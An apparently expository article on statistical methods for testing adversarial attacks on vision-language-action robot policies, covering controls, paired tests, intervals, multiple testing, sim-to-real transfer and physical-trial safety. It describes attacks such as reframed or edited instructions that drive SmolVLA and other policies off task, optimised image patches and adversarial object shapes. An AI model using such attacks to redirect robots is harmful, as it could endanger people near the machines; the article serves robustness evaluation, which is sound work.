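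Keeping only the seeds that succeeded in a single clean run can make a harmless change appear to lower the success rate. For example, a policy might succeed 80% of the time on every seed. The tester runs each seed once without an attack, keeps the seeds that succeed, and uses those same runs as the baseline, so the clean success rate is 100%. If the tester reruns those seeds with a harmless change, about 80% will succeed, and the change will seem to have caused a drop of 20 percentage points. Holding the random choices fixed reduces this bias but may not remove it, because a trivial change can turn a narrow success into a failure.

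Choosing seeds with one set of clean runs and measuring the clean success rate with another keeps the selection from inflating the measured drop. Testing a harmless change, such as random noise, on the chosen seeds is also a good check. In Pan and colleagues' main test, random noise didn't lower the success rate on the nine seeds they kept, so selection can't explain the drop of 0.98 under attack.

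Filtering also changes which episodes the result covers. The remaining seeds are those the policy handles comfortably, and a policy that is already struggling may be easier to disrupt. The filtered rate could therefore understate the attack's effect on a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Tae and Lee avoid discarding anything by dividing the loss of success by the clean success rate. A tester who does filter can also report the rate for all seeds and the number removed, which takes almost no extra work if the attack has already run on every seed.

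## Controls, sample size and what a zero means

In his first test of a real policy, theproductionagent ran SmolVLA on one pick-and-place task in LIBERO, with ten episodes per attack. One reframed instruction drove the robot off its task in all ten episodes, and another that substituted a different goal did so in six. Visual changes and text in the scene had no effect, and the robot never went off task without an attack.

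Ten out of ten is good evidence that the reframing worked on that task, but it doesn't show whether the reframing would work on other tasks or whether any change of wording would have done the same. Provael's August funding appeal describes a later run that addressed both questions, with 50 episodes per condition across all ten tasks of the Object suite. A hit in this table is an episode in which the robot left its configured normal range, a limit the project has not calibrated.

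| Condition | Hits in 50 episodes | 95% interval (%) | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframed instruction | 44 | 76.2–94.4 | – |
| No attack | 3 | 2.1–16.2 | The robot leaves its normal range anyway |
| Harmless reword | 1 | 0.4–10.5 | Any unfamiliar wording would do this |
| Nonsense text | 0 | 0–7.1 | Any unexpected text would do this |

### What the controls rule out

The episodes without an attack show how often the success predicate is met by accident. At 3 in 50, accidents could explain only a small part of the 44 hits. The harmless reword matters because each LIBERO task comes with one fixed sentence, so a policy's training may not have included any other wording. If the reword had scored 30 out of 50, the reframing would mostly have shown that SmolVLA is fragile to changes in wording. The nonsense text tests the effect of removing a usable command, which apparently isn't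 enough to send the arm somewhere unusual.

Together, the controls make it likely that something specific to the reframed sentence caused the hits, but they don't show what it was. A closer control would match the reframing in length and style but still clearly ask for the original task.

It would also help to know how often the robot completed its task under each control. A robot that stood still when it received nonsense would score zero hits, even though the text had stopped it from working. Provael's project card gives completion figures for two conditions: 42 of 50 without an attack and 0 of 50 with the reframing. The first figure shows that SmolVLA could do these tasks when it wasn't attacked. With the reframing, the robot failed in all 50 episodes, including six in which it never left its normal range.

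### Pairing episodes by task and seed

Each attacked episode in the later run has a matching episode with the same task and seed, because the starting state can affect the outcome more than the condition does. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) compared two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting positions. Both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If a tester had by chance used the hard position mainly for the attacked episodes, a harmless change would have seemed to cause the failures.

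The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both episodes had the same outcome. Let n₁₀ be the number of pairs in which only the attacked episode was a hit, and n₀₁ the number in which only the clean one was. If the attack has no effect, each of these pairs is as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version, as *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives it, is

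p = min(1, 2 · Σ C(n₁₀ + n₀₁, i) · 2^−(n₁₀ + n₀₁))

where the sum runs from i = 0 to the smaller of the two counts, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The result is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the attack does nothing.

The totals alone don't determine p. With hits in 20 of 50 attacked episodes and 14 of 50 clean ones, p is 0.031 if only six pairs differ, all in the same direction, but 0.36 if 18 pairs differ in one direction and 12 in the other. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests language-model agents on the design of scientific instruments, therefore reports the counts of differing pairs as well as p. It also uses the exact form of the test throughout, because the common approximation is unreliable when few pairs differ. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) switches to the exact form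 below 25 differing pairs. A computer calculates either version instantly, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

### Three different benign counts

Provael's card compares the 44 hits with "0 benign twins", but a few lines later it gives 2 hits in 50 episodes without an attack. The August appeal gives 3 in 50. The published p-value, 4.6 × 10⁻¹³, helps to explain the first two figures. If 42 pairs differ in one direction and none in the other,

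p = 2 × 0.5⁴² ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹³

which matches apart from rounding. Two benign hits would produce this split if the attack also scored a hit in both of those pairs, since 44 − 2 = 42. "0 benign twins" would then mean that in no pair was the clean episode the only hit. With no benign hits at all, 44 pairs would differ and p would be 1.1 × 10⁻¹³.

However, task completion gives the same split, since the robot completed 42 tasks without the attack and none with it. The published p-value could therefore be for either comparison.

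The August appeal gives a different value, p = 2.3 × 10⁻¹³, which fits 43 discordant pairs in one direction and none in the other. Comparing the reframing with the harmless reword (44 hits against 1) would produce that split, but comparing it with the episodes without an attack (44 against 3) can't, whichever pairs those 3 hits fell in. The two benign counts may come from separate runs. Publishing n₁₀ and n₀₁ beside each p-value would have resolved these questions.

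None of these discrepancies changes the main finding. Even if all three benign hits fell in pairs where the attack failed, p would still be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### When a pair is not really a pair

Two episodes with the same task, seed and number can still start from different states. In *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Islam (2026) ran four copies of LIBERO at once through LeRobot, a widely used robot-learning library. Some copies ended their episodes early and others late. The next four episodes should have started from states 4, 5, 6 and 7 but started from 20, 5, 22 and 7. The study used simple scripted controllers and no trained VLA, so it doesn't show how often this happens in published work.

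An attack test seems especially likely to trigger the fault. A clean episode usually ends when the robot completes its task, while an episode with a successful attack often runs to the time limit. The attack could therefore change the starting states of later episodes, and the tester would be comparing different scenes. When Islam ran the early-ending and late-ending episodes as separate jobs, all 160 pairs matched.

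In another mode, which used one copy of the simulator, every episode started from state 0, so ten episodes would test the same starting state ten times. Islam couldn't determine whether LeRobot or the test software caused this.

The fix is to log the starting state that the simulator actually used, preferably with a fingerprint of the first camera image, and compare the two logs before calculating anything. In Islam's invented example, wrong pairing changes the p-value from 0.109 to 0.00003. The example overstates the effect of pairing, because the gap between the two success rates also grows from 15 to 40 percentage points, and re-pairing the same results can't change that gap.

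### Outcomes that change without an attack

Even a correctly matched pair can differ by chance if the policy chooses its actions partly at random. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with π0.5 on four tasks in the RoboTwin simulator. The researchers were studying a program that rescues a failing robot and wanted to know how many failures a plain re-run would have fixed.

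| Task | Success, first run (%) | Successes that failed on a re-run (%) | Failures that succeeded on a re-run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8 | 27.9 | 43.3 |
| Place an object to the left | 38.3 | 33.6 | 20.8 |
| Place an object to the right | 34.0 | 41.8 | 21.5 |

In an attack test, if a tester kept only the hammer episodes that the robot had completed, an attack that did nothing would appear to make 36.8% of them fail. McNemar's test avoids this problem because it also counts the episodes that went from failure to success, and a plain re-run produces about as many of those as episodes that went from success to failure.

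The simulator added no randomness. When Sheng and colleagues also fixed the random noise from which π0.5 builds its actions, each of 100 seeds gave the same outcome in all three runs. They let the noise vary in their main tests because a robot in use would have it too. Either choice is defensible, but a tester who lets it vary should also re-run the same seeds with nothing changed, as a further control. For 50 episodes on SmolVLA, that would cost about $1.50.

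Success rates can also shift between launches of the same test. Over eleven launches with identical code and seeds, π0.5's success rate on the hammer task varied by 14.5 percentage points, while ordinary sampling would explain only about 9. Sheng and colleagues found no cause. An attacked run and a clean run launched at different times could therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the attack. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the conditions within one session, without telling the scorer which is which. Provael ran its reframing and all three controls inside one report, which is a good safeguard against this problem.

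### What range of rates fits the result

The intervals in the first table come from Wilson's formula, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) sets out for robot success rates. For k hits in n episodes, with p̂ = k/n, the two ends are

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 44 hits in 50 episodes, this gives roughly 76% to 94%. For 10 out of 10, it gives 72% to 100%, so the perfect score in the first test was compatible with an attack that fails a quarter of the time.

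The formula is simpler after zero hits. The lower end is 0 and the upper end is z²/(n + z²).

| Episodes, all without a hit | Upper end of the interval (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 3.7 |

The first test's zeros for visual changes and scene text were therefore very weak evidence that these attacks don't work. An attack that works 20% of the time would fail in all ten episodes about one time in nine.

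Wilson's formula also assumes that episodes are independent, but episodes of the same task usually aren't. Provael's 50 pairs cover ten tasks, or five per task if divided evenly. If an attack always or never works on a given task, the 50 pairs contain only ten separate results. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a task. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, 50 episodes are equivalent to about 17 independent ones.

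The project's published interval allows for this and runs from 72% to 100%. Wilson's formula gives the same interval for 10 out of 10, so the project may have counted each task as a single result. Repeatedly resampling whole tasks, the other common method, could also give this interval if the six misses fell in only one or two tasks. For the benign rate, the card gives an interval of 0 to 27.8% after zero hits, which fits ten results, not 50. That interval could come from the same way of counting or be left over from the first test.

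McNemar's test has the same weakness. Sheng and colleagues ran each seed three times, and they warn that the test's p-values may be too small because it treats the repeats as independent. Instead, they used intervals from resampling whole seeds 20,000 times. Provael's p-value is so small that clustering makes little difference to the conclusion about whether the attack worked on these tasks, but clustering matters much more for estimating how often the attack would work on a new task.

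*Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* points out that an interval for each condition doesn't replace the paired test. The intervals for two conditions can overlap even when one condition does better in nearly all the pairs whose outcomes differ.

### How many episodes a test needs

With 50 pairs and no hits in the clean episodes, an attack needs at least six hits to bring p below 0.05. An attack that works 20% of the time would reach six hits in about 95% of such tests, but one that works 10% of the time would do so in only about 38%. With ten pairs, even an attack that works half the time would usually go undetected.

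Small differences between two moderate rates are much harder to establish. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about 356 independent trials per policy. Results for single tasks also need more episodes than most papers run. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten episodes per task and estimates the uncertainty at about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for any claim about a single task.

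A reported percentage needs the number of episodes beside it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared a policy that succeeded 15 times in 18 with one that succeeded 11 times in 17, and estimated an 11% probability that the second was actually better. With ten times as many trials at the same percentages, that probability fell to nearly zero.

Starting with 50 pairs and adding more if the result is close invalidates an ordinary test, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed a test called STEP that permits repeated looks. The tester fixes the maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP spreads the allowed risk of a false positive across them.

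Two of Snyder and colleagues' experiments on real robots resemble an attack test, because they ran one policy under two conditions. In a cleaning task, success fell from 80% with familiar objects to 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP reached a decision after 8 to 13 trials per condition. In the other experiment, they made distracting objects more common, and success fell from 68% to 59%. STEP was still undecided after 100 trials per condition. If those were the true rates, the test would need a limit of about 500 trials to give a confident answer. Snyder and colleagues stress that an undecided test doesn't show that the distractors were harmless.

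A later method, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit, such as the share of subtasks that a robot completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as a running total of evidence that starts at 1:

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ · (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the two episodes in a pair, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets before using those scores. The test stops when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk of a false positive. With ξ fixed at 0.5 for illustration, each pair in which only the attacked episode is a hit multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough to stop the test. On five simulated tasks with a plan of 2,000 episodes, N-SCORE needed 598 episodes with partial-credit scores, while STEP needed 1,280 with pass-or-fail scores.

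A sequential test would probably stop after about ten pairs on an attack as strong as the reframing. That would show that the attack works but leave a wide interval around its success rate. The tester also needs to shuffle the tasks, since otherwise all ten pairs could come from the first two tasks. Sequential tests are most useful on physical robots, where each episode takes a person's time. In simulation, where an episode costs three cents, running all 50 pairs is usually better.

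### Testing many attacks at once

A tester who tries enough attacks will eventually see one appear to succeed by chance. If none of Provael's 42 attacks worked and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴², or about 88%. The real figure would be lower, though still too high to ignore, because the exact McNemar test has a false positive rate below 5% when few pairs differ.

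The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. The Holm correction is a little less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The project used Holm and reports an adjusted value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹², six times the original. That fits the six attacks covered by the card's results: three on the instruction, plus the patch, the decoy object and the scene text.

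The correction makes no important difference for such a strong attack. It matters more for the goal-substitution attack in the first test, which succeeded in 6 of 10 episodes. If those episodes were paired and there were four attacks in total, the correction would raise the p-value from 0.031 to 0.094.

Correcting for many tests can require only a few extra hits. With 50 pairs and no benign hits, the strongest attack needs six hits to reach significance if it is the only one tested, eight if it is one of six, and eleven if it is one of 42.

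Testers also have to decide which comparisons to count when correcting for multiple testing. *Power-of-Two Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neurons for Event-Driven Vision-Language-Action Inference* (2026) divides 25 comparisons into two planned groups, which it corrects separately, and 16 exploratory comparisons, which it doesn't correct. *NeutronGym* applies no correction but recommends treating only results with p below 0.001 as confirmed. Either approach is reasonable if the tester sets the groups or the threshold before seeing the results.

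The best of several attacks tends to look better than it is. The reframing attack succeeded in 88% of its episodes, but the three instruction attacks together scored 62 hits in 150 episodes (41%), and the other two scored only 18 in 100. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the reframing result, though, because the attack had already stood out in the first test and held up on more tasks. Sheng and colleagues saw the more usual pattern when they repeated a promising result on new seeds and the average gain fell from 6.9 to 3.9 percentage points.

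In security testing, strict corrections make it easier to wrongly dismiss an attack that works occasionally. If an attack is significant before the correction but not after it, running it again on 50 new seeds is better than recording a null result. The rerun would cost about $3, including matching clean episodes.

### What a zero can mean

In the later run, the patch, the decoy object and the scene text each succeeded in 0 of 50 episodes. Based on the 95% Wilson interval, each could still work up to 7.1% of the time, or more often if episodes of the same task tend to have the same outcome. The card also combines the two visual attacks into 0 of 100, which lowers the upper limit to 3.7%, but that limit applies only to their average success rate.

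A zero has at least four possible explanations, and the attack success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

| Explanation | How to check it | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy resists this kind of attack | Run the strongest published attack of the same kind | It has no effect either |
| The attack is weak | Run it on a policy that similar attacks are known to break | It has no effect there either |
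| The altered input never arrived | Compare the policy's actions with a clean run that uses the same random noise | The actions are identical |
| The task doesn't depend on this input | Remove the input entirely, for example with a black picture or an empty command | The robot still completes the task |

Provael's maintainer favours the second explanation for the patch. The card cites three papers that report far more successful patch attacks, and concludes that the project "has no image-space patch attack" and that the zeros measure that absence, not the policy's safety. This reading is sensible, and DRIFT's results on π0 and π0.5 show how much a stronger patch can do. But nobody has shown that a stronger patch would break SmolVLA, so its resistance to patches is still unknown.

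The benign episodes produced two or three hits and the patched episodes none, which is weak evidence that the patch reached the policy. If it had not, and the random noise had been the same, the patched episodes should have repeated those hits. Either something changed what the policy did, or the noise differed between runs. Comparing the logged actions would show which.

The zero for scene text is harder to interpret. The reframing changed what SmolVLA did, so language does affect the policy, but it may still be unable to read signs or have no tendency to act on them.

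The decoy object raises a fifth possibility, that the attack had an effect the predicate couldn't detect. A robot might pick up a decoy next to the right object without leaving its normal range. Task completion rates for these 50 episodes would show whether anything like this happened.

The wording of a null result should reflect these doubts. Sheng and colleagues found no gain on three of their four tasks after 972 pairs per task, and wrote that they had detected no effect, not that there was none. To call two conditions equivalent, they required the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely within a preset margin of 5 percentage points either side of zero. An attack test can adopt the same rule, with a margin that depends on how much harm a rare successful attack could do.

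Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 380 independent episodes with no hits. Spending about $12 on this would make little sense for the current patch, because the limit would apply only to that patch, which the maintainer already considers inadequate. The question of whether to run more episodes after a zero will come up often, since the maintainer expects that most of the 12 attack families untested in August could also score 0 of 50.

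## From the simulator to a physical robot

A simulator gives an attack ideal conditions. The software inserts the calculated pattern into the image with its colours unchanged, the lighting stays constant, and the simulation can pause while the policy computes its next action. On a physical robot, a camera captures a printed copy of the pattern under real lighting, and the arm may keep moving while the policy computes. Most of these differences can weaken an attack, but they can also make its effects worse.

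| What changes | How it can weaken an attack | How it can make the effects worse |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Printers can't reproduce every colour, and glossy paper reflects lamps | One printed object can appear in every camera's picture at once |
| Lighting and exposure | Shadows and automatic exposure alter the pattern's colours | Unusual light may already have brought the policy close to failure |
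| Viewing angle | The pattern looks tilted or blurred, or leaves the picture | The pattern can fill most of a wrist camera's picture when the arm comes close |
| Contact | Friction or an obstacle can stop a wrong movement | Objects slip, tip over and break after errors that a simulator forgives |
| Delay | A briefly visible pattern may fall between two pictures | The arm carries out wrong actions until new ones arrive |

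A robot arm keeps moving during the delay between taking a picture and acting on it. If the arm moves at 25 cm per second and the delay is 0.2 seconds, it moves 5 cm before it reacts to anything new. If it carries out a full one-second chunk of actions between pictures, it moves 25 cm before it takes the next one.

A bright sheet of paper can make a camera with automatic exposure darken the whole picture, which may disturb the policy regardless of what is printed on the sheet. A control test with a plain or randomly patterned sheet of similar brightness in the same place would reveal this effect.

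An attack on the command text avoids most of these problems. Effects also aren't always weaker on a physical robot than in simulation. In Lu, Chen and colleagues' sensor tests, the physical arm often did worse than the simulated one.

### Attacks tested on physical arms

Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials of their largest-error patch on a UR10e arm with one fixed webcam. The patch had caused 100% failure in simulation, but the physical robot failed about 43% of the time. If all 100 trials included the patch, the 95% confidence interval for that failure rate is about 34% to 53%. The main text mentions three tasks, but the supplement lists four: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot in a bowl, and turning a pot upright.

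The gap of 57 percentage points can't all be attributed to printing and lighting, because the tasks, scenes and scoring also differed. On the physical arm, Wang and colleagues considered only tasks that the robot could do without the patch, whereas the simulated failure rate includes ordinary failures. They also rotated and skewed the patch at random while calculating it, to imitate changes of viewpoint, but pasted it into the simulated pictures without rotating or skewing it. The simulator results therefore don't show how much a tilted view would have weakened the patch.

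The paper reports no test of a blank or random patch on the arm, so it isn't clear how many of the failures came from the pattern. It also reports that the arm moved erratically when the attack worked, and describes this as a serious risk to people nearby. Because of that risk, a 43% failure rate calls for the same precautions as a 100% rate.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tried their small command edits on an SO-100, a small six-axis arm, after training the models further on recordings from that arm. As in simulation, the robot had to be able to complete both the original task and the attacker's task when directly commanded to do each. They report that the models did the original task reliably with the original command, but that success "collapses" with the edited one. According to their project page, this happened with all three models they tested on the arm.

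The hardware evidence is much weaker than the paper's simulator results. The main text gives no number of trials, and the project page has a placeholder where the hardware chart belongs. The reported finding also concerns the original task, which a robot would fail just by dropping the bowl, whereas in simulation the attack counted only if the robot also completed the attacker's task. The abstract mentions redirection on hardware, but a success rate for it would be far more informative.

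The search for an edit is also harder to run on a physical arm, because nobody can put a bowl back in exactly the same place for every rerun. If a tester finds the edit in simulation and then uses it on the arm, the result is a transfer rate, which measures how often the edit also works on the arm.

### Object shapes that cause failures in both settings

Simulated and real results agree much better when the attack changes an object's shape instead of its appearance. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for shapes that make a policy fail. The software moves a few points on the surface of a 3D model, bends the rest smoothly, and runs the policy on the new object in a simulator. It keeps the shapes that cause the most failures and varies them again. The search is black-box, since it needs only the policy's success rates.

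The researchers then 3D-printed two altered versions of a plug and tested each 40 times on a physical arm. They also trained the policy further on each altered shape, in simulation only, and repeated the tests.

| Plug | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the arm (%) | In simulation after further training (%) | On the arm after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 90 | 87.5 and 96.0 | 85 and 95 |
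| Altered shape 1 | 25 | 22.5 | 87.8 | 90 |
| Altered shape 2 | 45 | 55 | 93.8 | 82.5 |

The original plug has two figures after training because the researchers trained a separate policy for each altered shape. With 40 trials, the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 38% for the first altered shape and 40% to 69% for the second, so chance could explain the differences between the simulator and the arm. After further training, the robot could insert both altered plugs, which shows that the earlier failures came from the policy and not from an impossible task.

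Grasping tests on a different arm showed similar drops, with 20 trials for each altered object. Success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

These results probably transferred so well because a shape doesn't depend on how a camera records it. The plug policy works from measured positions and doesn't use camera images at all. The experiment is good evidence that the simulator handled contact well in this task, but it doesn't show whether a printed pattern would still work under real lighting. Goel and colleagues caution that their simulator only approximates contact and friction, and that the results may not transfer for every task or object.

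### Predicting failures from edited pictures

Physical trials are slow, so researchers have looked for ways to predict their results. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, which estimates how well a policy will perform in a changed scene before anyone sets it up.

RoboART starts with pictures from the beginning of ordinary episodes. An image generator edits them to match a written description, such as blue light or a person standing by the table. It produces four versions of each picture, and a vision-language model chooses the most accurate one or rejects them all.

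The policy then processes each edited picture, and RoboART compares the policy's internal features with those for ordinary training pictures. For two sets of features a and b, the distance is

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

RoboART averages the distances to the closest five or ten ordinary pictures, depending on the policy, and flags the edited picture if the average is above a threshold. The prediction is simply

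predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged

The threshold depends on the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions. Both policies in the study succeeded about 65% of the time, so about 35% of ordinary pictures should exceed the threshold. If 90% of the pictures with a changed table height exceeded it, the predicted success rate would be 10%. The method assumes that unusual pictures lead to failures, which isn't guaranteed, so it needs physical trials to test this assumption.

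Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 such trials with two policies that grasp objects, neither of them a VLA. They tested twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. Each policy ran at least 20 episodes per condition. The predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations, which measure how closely RoboART's ordering of the conditions matched the real one, were 0.8 and 0.7.

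Some results would have been hard to predict. For one policy, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person close to the table made little difference.

Majumdar and colleagues describe the prediction errors as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials. If the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 trials differs from it by about 9 points on average. The description therefore fits the 10-point error, but the average error of 19 points is about twice as large as chance would explain.

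The predictions were still useful for deciding where to collect more data. The researchers recorded about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where one policy was predicted to perform worst. After further training, the policy's success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

RoboART has limits even for ordinary changes. Its edits change the colour of the light but not the shadows. It edits each camera's picture separately, so a new object may not look consistent from two angles. It also can't detect a change that doesn't show in a picture, such as a heavier object.

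### Why these predictions don't cover optimised attacks

A prediction about lighting or distracting objects is of very little use for judging the effect of an optimised patch. If a tester asked the image generator for a colourful sticker, it would draw an ordinary one, and the prediction would apply to something like a random patch. In Tae and Lee's simulator tests, a random patch hardly affected π0, while an optimised one in the same place made it fail nearly every task. The difference came from the optimised patch's exact pixel values, which a written description doesn't contain.

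The link between unusual features and failure may also not hold for changes calculated from the policy's weights. Majumdar and colleagues tested it on visible changes chosen without using the weights. A small calculated change might disturb the actions while keeping the features close to those for ordinary pictures, and RoboART would then predict too few failures. RoboART also uses only the first picture of each episode, and it predicts how often the robot will fail, not whether it will do what an attacker wants.

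RoboART can therefore help a tester choose which ordinary changes to try on the arm, and it can indicate that a planned control condition is already difficult for the policy. A tester who wants to learn about an optimised attack has to run that attack.

### Using a video model as a simulator

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind went further and simulated whole episodes with a video model. The researchers trained Veo 2, which normally generates video from text, on recordings of robots. Given the current pictures and a series of planned arm positions, the model predicts what four cameras will show next. The policy responds to the predicted pictures with new actions, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot completed its task.

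The team compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. Some instructions were reworded, contained typing errors or were in other languages. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

The team also edited scenes to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests on only four kinds of change.

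The videos can also show how a policy fails. When the instruction named an unfamiliar pink brush, the robot reached for a familiar banana. In an injection test, this failure could look like a successful attack if the attacker's target was the more familiar object.

The method's most relevant use for security testing is searching for dangerous behaviour. The team generated scenes with hazards and ambiguous instructions, such as a request for "the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. They found potentially unsafe behaviour in the video model and reproduced some examples on a physical robot. These examples show that the method can find real problems, but they are too few to establish how often its warnings are correct.

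None of these tests used an optimised pattern. Veo compresses each picture into a smaller representation before predicting the next ones, which could change fine details. A patch might therefore fail in the video model because its pixels had changed, even if a printed copy would work. Before using a video model to test a patch, a tester should check whether the patch still looks the same after several seconds of generated video.

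### How well simulated scores match real ones

Researchers usually check a simulator by running the same policies on a physical robot and comparing the success rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) sets out three common measures. Pearson correlation is high when simulated and real scores lie close to a straight line. Spearman correlation considers only the order of the policies. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also considers how much each wrong ordering matters:

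MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ )

Here n is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The metric is 0 when the simulator orders all the policies correctly. A swap counts more the further apart the two policies' real success rates are.

Recent studies report moderate to nearly perfect agreement between simulated and real results. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulated copy of a real workspace ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports predicted success rates that differed from real ones by 2.41 percentage points on average. Agreement was weaker in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, where the simulator's ranking of five policies had a Kendall correlation of 0.60 with published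 real rankings. At that correlation, about eight of the ten possible pairs are in the right order.

Many of these comparisons involve only a few policies, and a simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026) combines results across tasks because rankings of only four methods are unstable. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) directly compares simulated and real results for only three policies on one task, because recreating the simulated scenes accurately in a real room is very difficult. Two of the policies succeeded both in simulation and in the real room, and the third failed in both.

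Simulated success rates can also be inaccurate even when they correlate highly with real ones. In *DREAM*, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success for nearly every policy and task, although the rankings were perfect. If a tester compared attacked episodes on the arm with clean episodes in the simulator, an error of that size could hide the effect of a modest attack or suggest an effect where there was none. Attacked and clean episodes therefore have to come from the same setting, either the arm or the simulator.

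More importantly, these studies compare policies that are not under attack. A simulator might rank policies correctly and still be wrong about which attacks work, because a patch can depend on details of the image that ordinary tasks don't. To check this, a tester can apply the same measures to attacks instead of policies. Suppose three attacks have ASRs of 90%, 20% and 40% in simulation but 50%, 30% and 10% on the arm. Only the second and third attacks are ranked in the wrong order in simulation, and their real rates differ by 20 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3, or about 0.13. The MMRV doesn't reflect the first attack's drop from 90% to 50%, so the tester should also report both rates for each attack.

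### Provael's planned trials

In its September 2026 funding appeal, Provael promised this kind of comparison between simulated and real results. The project had no hardware results yet, but its maintainer had written and frozen a protocol for the SO-ARM101, a small robot arm sold as a kit. By 31 October, the project was to publish on its site either the number of trials and the measured correlation between the two sets of results, or the exact obstacle and the cost of removing it.

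Web and news searches in early December 2026 found neither, although the project may have posted something on its own site. A delay wouldn't be surprising, since the maintainer had warned that the dates would slip if his full-time job became busy. He had budgeted $450 for the arm, including shipping and customs. The earlier August appeal had included no money for hardware.

Freezing the protocol before the trials is good practice, but a correlation between simulated and real results might not be very informative with the attacks tested so far. In simulation, the reframed instruction usually worked, while the patch, the decoy object and the scene text never did. A correlation across these four attacks would depend almost entirely on the reframed instruction. SmolVLA will probably also need further training for the new arm, as the models in the redirection study did, so the simulated and real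 results would come from different versions of the policy.

The maintainer thinks the project is most likely to fail because of weak transfer to hardware, and says he would publish that result too. It would be valuable to others who rely on simulated attacks.

### Running physical trials safely

Attack trials need stricter precautions than ordinary robot tests because they are meant to make the robot misbehave. Wang and colleagues summarise the usual safety measures. Some are meant to prevent collisions, such as limits on speed and force, safety zones, and software that predicts where people will move. Others detect collisions and respond to them. Wang and colleagues don't describe which of these measures they used in their own trials.

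The limits on speed, force and range should be in the arm's own controller, where an altered picture or command can't change them. Halving the speed cuts the arm's kinetic energy to a quarter and gives the operator more time to react. A force limit protects the table and the gripper, and a limit on the arm's range keeps it away from people and equipment if it swings wildly.

Nobody should be within the arm's reach while the motors have power, so the motors should be off when someone resets the objects between episodes. The operator should hold an emergency stop and test it at the start of each session. Some small arms have no brakes and drop when they lose power, so the space below them should be clear.

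Dummy objects can replace anything that might break or cause injury. A plastic bottle can stand in for glass and a blunt copy for a knife, as long as the copy looks similar enough that the policy treats it the same way. The tester should check this with clean episodes first. Scenes that would still be dangerous are better left in simulation. Google DeepMind's team used a video model partly because setting up scenes with sharp objects or broken glass can endanger people and the robot.

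A sensible first step is to run a stub policy that makes slow, scripted movements, to confirm that the limits and the emergency stop work. Clean episodes come next, then episodes with harmless changes, and finally episodes with the attack. Once everything works, the tester can alternate between these three conditions so that changes in daylight or wear on the gripper affect each condition equally.

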